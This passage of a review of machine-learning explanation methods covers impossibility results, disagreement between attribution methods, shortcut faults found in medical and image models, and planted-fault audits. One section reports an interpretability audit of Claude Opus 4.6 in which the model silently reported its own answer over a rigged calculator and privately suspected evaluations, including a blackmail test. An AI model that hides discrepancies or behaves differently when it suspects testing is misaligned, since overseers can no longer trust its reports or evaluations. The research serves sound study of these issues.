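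*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It also shows that scores for whole groups can succeed where scores for single inputs fail. In the example with A and B, a joint score of 1 would correctly predict the effect of removing both facts from either model, but it would not show whether removing one is enough.

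Günther and colleagues cover more methods. They assume that the recipient already knows the model's general type and its output for one case, and they call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the patterns of outputs that the model could produce on a sample of other cases. By this definition, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactuals are uninformative for both, unless they are guaranteed to be the closest ones.

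For gradients, the proof starts with any finite list of other cases and any outputs the model type allows for them. One can then give the function the required gradient at the explained case by changing it only in a tiny region around that case, which leaves the outputs on the list unchanged. Similar constructions work for the other methods, and collecting more explanations does not help as long as their number is finite.

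Explanations become informative once the recipient knows the model is simple enough. One way to make it simple enough is to limit how quickly its output can change, as in the guarantee described by Kim and Doshi-Velez. If the output can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and a counterfactual scores 0.1 above the threshold for a loan, then every applicant within a distance of 0.2 of the counterfactual would also pass. The lender would have to report both the limit and the score.

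These theorems concern certainty, and an engineer who tests every hint does not need it. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging and exploring data. They also do not calculate how much an explanation reveals about a model known to be simple. A tree with a depth limit of 50 meets their condition, but a single explanation might reveal very little about it.

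### When methods disagree

People who don't trust one explanation often try several. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down.

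The researchers turned these concerns into measures. For example, feature agreement is the share of top inputs that two methods have in common, so two lists of five that share three inputs score 0.6. Stricter measures also require the same position or direction. They compared six methods on four datasets:

- A neural network predicted the risk category that COMPAS had given to defendants, using seven facts about each. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those facts were negatively correlated for several defendants.
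- Another network sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions.
- On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored patches of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a linear model adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each year of age and 0.1 for each point of stroke severity, and a patient is 20 years older than average, with a stroke 2 points more severe. The gradient ranks severity first, because 0.1 is larger than 0.05. SHAP ranks age first, because age has added 1.0 to this patient's log-odds and severity only 0.2. The gradient is the better guide to how one more point of severity would change the prediction, while SHAP better explains why this patient's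 prediction differs from the average.

Anyone can check both rankings against the weights of a linear model. When the model is opaque, a data scientist cannot easily tell whether the rankings differ because they measure different things or because of an error. In 86% of responses to a separate online study by Krishna and colleagues, participants either resolved conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

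*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct. For example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly about A and B, but neither method distinguishes "and" from "or".

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision is wrong

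Freiesleben and colleagues asked whether a rejected loan applicant can tell from common explanations if the bank made a mistake. They call a decision epistemically incorrect if it conflicts with the bank's own policy, given the applicant's true chance of repayment. For example, a bank that lends to anyone with a repayment chance above 50% makes such an error if it refuses someone whose recorded facts imply a 70% chance.

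An applicant cannot identify an error from an explanation alone and has to combine it with a rule of thumb, such as that nearly identical people should get the same decision. If a counterfactual shows that the model would approve someone nearly identical to the applicant, and the rule holds in this case, then one of the two decisions must be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the applicant cannot conclude more than this, because the mistake may be in the other decision.

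They show this with an invented bank that scores applicants by a single number x between 0 and 1, where x is also the true chance of repayment. The bank's faulty model estimates the chance as 2x for applicants up to 0.5 and as 2 − 2x above that, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2 but would approve one at 0.26. The applicant at 0.2 has found a real fault, but finding it does not help their case, because the bank should have refused both applicants.

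LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. The rule of thumb here is that a higher x should never reduce the estimated chance of repayment. For an applicant at x = 0.6, the faulty model's estimate falls as x rises, so LIME gives x a negative weight. If the surrogate fits closely enough, this conflict with the rule proves that the model's estimate is wrong somewhere nearby. Yet every decision in the region is right, because the model approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 and all of them deserve the loan.

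Like counterfactuals, anchors can reveal that there is a wrong decision somewhere nearby, but not which person it affects. Freiesleben and colleagues prove no theorem about Shapley values, but they expect their main conclusion to hold for other explanation methods. They also note that one version of Shapley values relies heavily on the model's output for people very unlike the applicant. The results also depend on the rule of thumb being correct, which it may not be. For example, a bank can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

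They propose other evidence for challenging a decision. An applicant might show that the bank used a wrong fact and that the model approves the loan once someone corrects it. To do this, the applicant needs access to the record and a chance to run the model again. A counterfactual is a poor substitute because it mentions only a few facts, and the error may be in one it leaves out. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise calls counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. An applicant might also offer facts that the model never considered, as a student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and early drafts.

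The remaining kind of evidence comes from the Rashomon set, the many models that fit the data about equally well. If 30 of 100 such models would approve the loan and 70 would refuse it, at least 30 are wrong about this applicant, whichever decision is right. A bank that picked its model from the set at random therefore ran at least a 30% risk of error. This is a good reason to review the refusal, but it does not prove the refusal wrong, since the 70 may be right.

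### What still works, and where transparency begins

Some post-hoc methods are provably reliable for some purposes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee this. Most attribution methods also correctly recover the weights of a linear model.

Someone with query access can also test a question directly instead of using an attribution. For example, an examiner can check whether a watermark affects an X-ray classifier by changing the watermark many times and watching the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change to ten pixels shifts the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how quickly the output can change, and the number of queries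 needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The examiner also has to suspect the watermark before testing it.

Lipton does not treat the distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation as absolute, because some post-hoc work studies the parts of the model itself. In one project he describes, researchers altered pictures to strengthen the response of chosen units in an image network. Dog faces appeared all over the pictures, probably because the network had trained on many photographs of animals. Although the method is post-hoc, it gives a clue to what those units respond to.

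The two approaches also meet in additive models, where each input contributes through its own curve. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP, in its common form, recovers these contributions exactly:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the data.

If an additive model's age curve adds 0.8 to one patient's log-odds and 0.3 on average, SHAP gives age a score of 0.5. This score applies only to that patient and doesn't show what the curve adds at other ages. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if their curves can jump without limit, because knowing a curve's height at one age then doesn't help predict its height at the next.

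## Faults found in real models by inspecting them

An explanation may help an engineer find a fault in a model even if it cannot prove that a particular decision was wrong. The argument that interpretability helps with diagnosis rests largely on reported cases of this kind. The best-known cases are now old, and in some of them a test on new data showed a problem before anyone looked inside the model.

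### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and a lead of about 0.02 on another.

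The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used such predictions to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed that treatment.

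The team decided not to try the neural network on patients. They knew ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they could not see what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have rated them as low-risk too. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive number.

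Caruana and colleagues infer that the network must have learned the asthma pattern because the simpler program had. This is likely, since the pattern was in the data, but nobody had found it in the network. Anyone able to query the network could have checked by submitting the same patient with and without asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They trained an additive model that included some pairs of inputs on 9,847 patients. It scored 0.857 on the other 4,352, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, as well as lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Another graph led them to discover that 91% of patients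 had a recorded heart rate of zero, the code for a rate that was normal or had not been measured.

An expert can repair the additive model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing its graph. Deleting the asthma input and retraining may work less well, because wheezing is also among the 46 facts and the retrained model might use it as a partial substitute.

A test on new patients would probably have missed this fault, because their doctors would also have sent people with asthma to intensive care and the prediction of low risk would again have been correct. Exposing the fault would require data on asthma patients who went without that care, and Caruana (2017) points out in lecture slides that collecting such data would be unethical. A simple table of death rates might have shown the pattern without any model, but it would not have separated the effect of asthma from that of age.

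The case also shows that a fault can depend on how the model is used. In later slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict what happens to patients under existing care. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to change that care.

### The horse tag

A well-known case from image recognition began with heatmaps. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a classifier that used an older method, Fisher vectors, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately in the standard test.

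The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn until every pixel has a score. The network's heatmaps of these scores were brightest on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small text tag giving their source.

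The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's horse score but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they directly show how the output depends on the tag.

The standard test could not reveal the fault because its horse pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags. Testing the model on untagged photographs from another source would probably have lowered its score for horses without showing why. A person looking through the horse pictures might have noticed the tags, although Lapuschkin and colleagues say nobody had.

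Their neural network also had a fault, which they missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. They found it with a program called SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can examine each group. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. When they padded the pictures differently, the network's outputs changed considerably. A test with different padding would have exposed this, but few testers would think to try one.

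Sometimes a person can find the problem just by watching the model work. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people do, and saw that its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. When they watched the games, they found that the network nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. Anyone watching the games could have seen this without a heatmap.

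### Chest X-rays and hospital markers

Outside testing played a much larger part in the X-ray cases. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but about 1% of the others.

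A neural network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and NIH scored an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both, but 0.815 in Indiana. Its score also fell when the same held-out images were tested separately by source, to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined score was higher because knowing the hospital makes it much easier to rank a mixed set. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without. A formula that used only the hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

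To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues trained networks on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how much the rate differed between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
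| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from hospitals they were trained on, and the worse they tended to do on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a clue.

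Inspection helped to show how a network could recognise the hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right. But most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source, so covering the tokens would not have stopped a network from recognising the hospital. The heatmaps also don't prove that the pneumonia network used the tokens, because they came from the hospital-recognising network.

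Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often trained networks on positive X-rays that all came from one collection and negative ones that all came from another. A team including Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek copied this approach to see what the networks learned. According to their department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), accuracy fell by half when the team tested the networks on images meant to represent new hospitals. The team used saliency maps and other explanation methods only after this test, and these highlighted left-right markers, the corners of the images and patients' diaphragms. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for networks trained on images from a single region.

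The team learned more about the cause from the explanations, but the outside test had already given a hospital enough reason to reject the networks. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, though there was evidence that several hospitals had deployed one of them, perhaps only for research.

Testing a model at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to recognise the tube. It would do well at any hospital that uses the same treatment, but could miss the condition in emergency patients who had not yet been treated. As with asthma, data from more hospitals would not help much, because good medical practice produces the misleading pattern everywhere.

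### Recent imaging cases

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained in advance for many possible uses, so one fault can spread to many products. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They combined 2,597 NIH X-rays with 535 images from a public collection. All the COVID-19 cases came from the public collection.

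The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but gave a false positive for 40% of the COVID-free patients in the public collection. An attribution method for pairs of images suggested that these errors arose because PubMedCLIP treated COVID-19 images as similar based on similar text printed on them. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that scoring each source separately also revealed the errors, but this required knowing where each image came from. The attribution method didn't require that knowledge, and developers could use it to find the problem before building a classifier for any particular disease.

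They found a related fault in a program that looks for manufacturing defects. Heatmaps showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in irrelevant parts of the picture. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which removed this detail, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Testing the program on new pictures shrunk the old way would not have revealed the problem.

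*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) combined inspection with repair on four medical datasets. Some of the misleading patterns in the data were real, and others were added for the experiment. One real pattern was that plasters in photographs of skin lesions appear mainly beside harmless ones. A network may learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless, which could be fatal for a patient with melanoma.

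Their method starts with a few images that an expert has identified as containing the object. A program finds a direction **h** in the network's internal values that separates these images from others, and gives every further image x the score

s(x) = **h** · **a**(x),

where **a**(x) is the list of internal values for that image. People check the highest-scoring images first and correct the labels, and the program then recalculates the direction. Developers can use the results to retrain the network or suppress the pattern. Once they know about the plasters, they can also test lesions with and without them separately, so the main contribution of inspection is to tell them which groups to compare.

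A model can also use a shortcut alongside proper evidence. In *Mask of Truth*, SHAP maps for a network that detects enlarged hearts highlighted pacemakers in some X-rays and the heart itself in others. Such a network could have a good average score at a new hospital and still do worse for patients with enlarged hearts and no pacemaker. Scoring those patients separately would reveal the problem.

### Turning Claude's activations into text

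Auditors of language models face a harder version of the same task, since they seldom know which of many possible behaviours to test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented a method that translates activations, the lists of numbers a model calculates for each token at each layer, into ordinary text. Anthropic had already used the method in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release.

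The method uses two further language models, both adapted from the one under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the average error

L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is the activation, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as

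1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still lose a substantial part of the information.

This formula doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model. Without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

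The audit included early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples.

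This is strong confirmation, because the training data exist independently of the method. But the strange replies had already revealed the fault, and inspection only helped find its cause. A program that compared the languages of prompts and replies in the training data might have found the cause too.

In another case, automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

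The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The second method does not settle whether the deception was planned, since a model could calculate 491 in advance either way.

The audit also looked for cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test in its written reasoning, but one description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

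Because nobody can check such a description against the model's actual beliefs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed as expected when they changed the situation. They sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Steering the model's internal values towards or away from awareness of a test moved the rate in the same direction. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

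These checks support comparisons between tests, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model thought it was being tested 20% of the time. The method also missed some clear cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer conversations than were identified from the model's written statements, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply. Even descriptions of tokens right beside those statements did not mention a test.

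More of the usual tests could not have revealed an unspoken suspicion that didn't change the model's behaviour. The researchers accept that auditors could ask the model afterwards, but it might lie or work out the answer only when asked. For safety, it matters more whether the suspicion changes what the model does, and auditors can study that by comparing its behaviour on realistic and artificial versions of the same task.

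The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could measure this only for claims about the text, so it is uncertain how far the same patterns hold for claims about the model's beliefs. They advise using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those by other means.

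### Missed faults and false alarms

Published cases don't show how often inspection succeeds, because they usually start with a fault that somebody found. Ten such cases could come from 12 inspections or from 1,000. Researchers learn about the faults that inspection missed only by luck or through a later method. For example, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports a belief that the 1990s pneumonia network had also learned to rate patients with chest pain or heart disease as low-risk. Nobody noticed at the time because the readable program had not learned rules about those conditions.

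Some faults are also hard for people to recognise. Networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it, according to research cited in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025). A heatmap helps little if the highlighted area looks normal to a radiologist. Even when shortcuts are visible, experts have to review large sets of maps by hand, as *RoentMod* (2025) notes. Programs such as SpRAy reduce this work, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy performed poorly on complex features and on data in which very few images lacked the shortcut.

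False alarms are just as hard to count. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) studied a network's 144 attention heads, which control how much the network draws on each patch of an image. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head concentrated more on the top left corner, where text is often printed, than on the lungs. Replacing the text with realistic tissue moved some of the head's attention back to the lungs.

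They then switched off that head in a network trained for diagnosis. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. When they switched off two more suspect heads, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many parts of the network share the fault, so that tests of its outputs cannot detect it. But the results are equally consistent with a network that registers the text without using it in diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against this kind of inference because a network's internal values may reveal which hospital an image came from even if its diagnoses do not depend on the hospital.

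Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnoses change would be a more direct test of this network. Researchers need models whose faults they already know to measure how often inspection in general misses faults or raises false alarms.

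## Tests with planted faults in image and tabular models

Researchers plant a known fault in a model, for example by pasting a text tag onto every training picture of one class. They then apply an explanation method to the trained model, or give the model to an auditor, and compare the findings with the planted fault.

A planted fault can make a model look better in an ordinary test. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to the happy recordings in a collection of emotional speech. The AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, presumably because the network could rely on the coughs.

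Knowing the right answer also gives a firmer standard than the usual scores for explanations. Researchers often mask the parts of an input that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. Bolaños and colleagues tried this on artificial drum recordings where they knew the position of every beat the model had to count. SHAP scored best on the masking test but worst at locating the beats.

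The fault has to be in the model as well as in the data, because a network may ignore a tag that it could have used. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked this by calculating

P(the model predicts class j with the tag added | it predicted another class without the tag),

where j is the class that had the tag in training. They counted a model as faulty if this probability was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and every signal they had planted.

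### Why the test needs clean models

If every model in a test is faulty, an auditor that always reports a fault gets a perfect score. The same problem can affect tests of attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to pictures and tested both networks that relied on the tag and networks that ignored it. They compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. In the results below, 1 means the two maps are identical.

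| Method | Hand X-rays, tag used | Hand X-rays, tag ignored | Dog breeds, tag used | Dog breeds, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It scored 0.88 for dog breeds when the network used the tag, but it still scored 0.81 when the network ignored the tag. The plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it than for the one that used it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in one of these maps could not conclude that the network was using it.

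### Snow and random weights

The best-known early test, in Ribeiro and Singh's 2016 paper on LIME, had no clean model for comparison. LIME fits a simple surrogate to a model's behaviour around one case. Ribeiro and Singh trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf and no husky had snow in the background. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

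The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The other two labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 said it might be using snow. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same pictures, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

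The explanations clearly helped the students identify the snow, although almost half of them had already thought of it after seeing the two mistakes. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because no students saw explanations of a sound classifier. Some might have lost trust in any model on a second look.

Another experiment in the paper did include a better model for comparison. Online workers saw explanations for two programs that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist. One program relied on details such as authors' names. The researchers had removed many of these details from the other program's training data. The flawed program scored 94.0% on the ordinary test, against 88.6% for the other, but 57.3% on a new collection of websites, against 69.0%. Most workers correctly chose the program that would do better in real use. But they knew they had to choose between two programs,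 which is easier than judging one alone.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) planted an extreme fault by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through the layers. A map that explains the network should change, because the network has lost everything it learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

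Plain gradients and GradCAM, which scores regions of a picture using the network's last convolutional layer, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any trained model, so an engineer could see a clear outline of a bird and learn nothing about the network.

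With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients scores partly reflect each pixel's brightness, so the bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the correlation between the old and new scores, counting their signs, fell to about zero almost immediately. The method therefore does depend on the network, though a person comparing the pictures could easily miss the change.

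*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a method passes these checks depends on the task. Its tests used pictures that combined two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the correct object and its maps looked different from those for a random network. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights. It doesn't show that the map can help find one bad pattern in a network that otherwise works, which is what an engineer usually needs to do.

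### Faults with and without a warning

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted subtler faults. They trained a network on images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal that had appeared in them, so it had learned to use the background.

They tested 15 attribution methods on this network. The maps scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a lenient reference, which was based on each method's own map of the background without the animal. Against a stricter reference that put all the weight on the background, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. Most methods therefore highlighted the background, though less exclusively than the lenient scores suggest.

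Wrong labels were much harder to detect. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. For each mislabelled picture, they compared the map from the network trained with the wrong label to the map from a network trained with the correct one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the wrong labels.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate each model from 1 (definitely do not sell) to 5 (definitely sell). With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model, 2 for the model with the background shortcut and 1 for the model trained on wrong labels. But the testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Most noticed that the shortcut model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still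 recommended selling it.

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues examined shortcuts that the engineer did not know about. If the engineer has only pictures without the tag, the maps can reveal the fault only by looking odd. For three of the four methods, the faulty and clean networks' maps of such pictures had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. The maps differed, but an engineer who has only the faulty network cannot make this comparison. When the planted signal was a blurred background, the methods worked poorly even if the user knew about it.

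The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers on a similar scale. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
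| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user chooses. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. People shown influential training pictures also gave the clean model a 3, so the pictures did not help them tell the two models apart.

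*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure of how far explanations of faulty and clean models differ, which works for every type of explanation. Detection requires a measurable difference, but the ratings above show that people may still not act on it.

### Finding shortcuts and removing them

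Engineers look for shortcuts to remove them. Delzer and Bender tested both finding and removing shortcuts on nine image classifiers. They had planted or strengthened the shortcut in eight of them. The ninth relied partly on size to classify the maturity of ovarian follicles, a shortcut it had learned from the original data.

They deliberately kept data scarce for the eight, with 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation, which means choosing between versions of a model. Each rare group, in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer, had only eight training and two validation pictures. One network looked for cancer in tissue samples from two hospitals whose images differed in colour. It scored 99.0% on the validation pictures but 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of pictures from each group.

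SpRAy, the program that sorts heatmaps into groups, produced usable groups for only five of the nine classifiers. It worked consistently only on simple artificial pictures in which the shortcut was a bright or dark background. In another dataset, most faces with a bold watermark were smiling. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-watermark group, but only six of them belonged there.

Automatic sorting almost never worked, so the researchers drew even the usable groups by hand on a plot of the heatmaps. They doubt that someone who did not already know about the shortcut could have got the same results.

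SpRAy sometimes grouped pictures by a pattern the researchers had not planned, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour behind blond people. The test counted these results as failures, although the networks may have been using those patterns. Researchers can score an auditor only on faults they know about, so a planted-fault test can penalise an auditor for a genuine discovery.

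Delzer and Bender also compared five methods of repair. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation gave the highest accuracy averaged over the groups for six of the nine classifiers. It alters pictures until the network changes its answer, then has a teacher judge whether the correct answer has changed too. If the correct answer is still the same, the method adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. For the faces with watermarks, the method raised accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6%. But the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, not a human expert, and Bender had helped to develop the method.

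The other four methods need to know which group each picture belongs to. One of them reached 79.8% accuracy on the follicles with the true groups, but only 68.8% with SpRAy's groups, which was below the unrepaired network's 72.5%. For the other eight classifiers, luck also affected the results because the validation sets were small. With two pictures in a rare group, a network can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on that group, so developers can easily choose the wrong version.

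### An audit of 32 stroke models

In November 2026, Liu and Yang reported a planted-fault test in which the auditor was itself a large language model. They trained four kinds of stroke model to predict two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, which gave eight clean models. From each they made three faulty copies by adding a function δ to the log-odds:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

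Each copy had one of three kinds of fault:

- For an under-predicted subgroup, δ is −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. A risk of 50% becomes 27%.
- For a reversed risk factor, δ = −2(f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with that factor set to a reference value. If drowsiness adds 0.8 to the log-odds, δ subtracts 1.6, so drowsiness now appears to protect the patient.
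- For an implausible step, δ is +1 or −1 for everyone above some cut-off. In one copy, a systolic blood pressure above 179 lowered the log-odds of death by 1.

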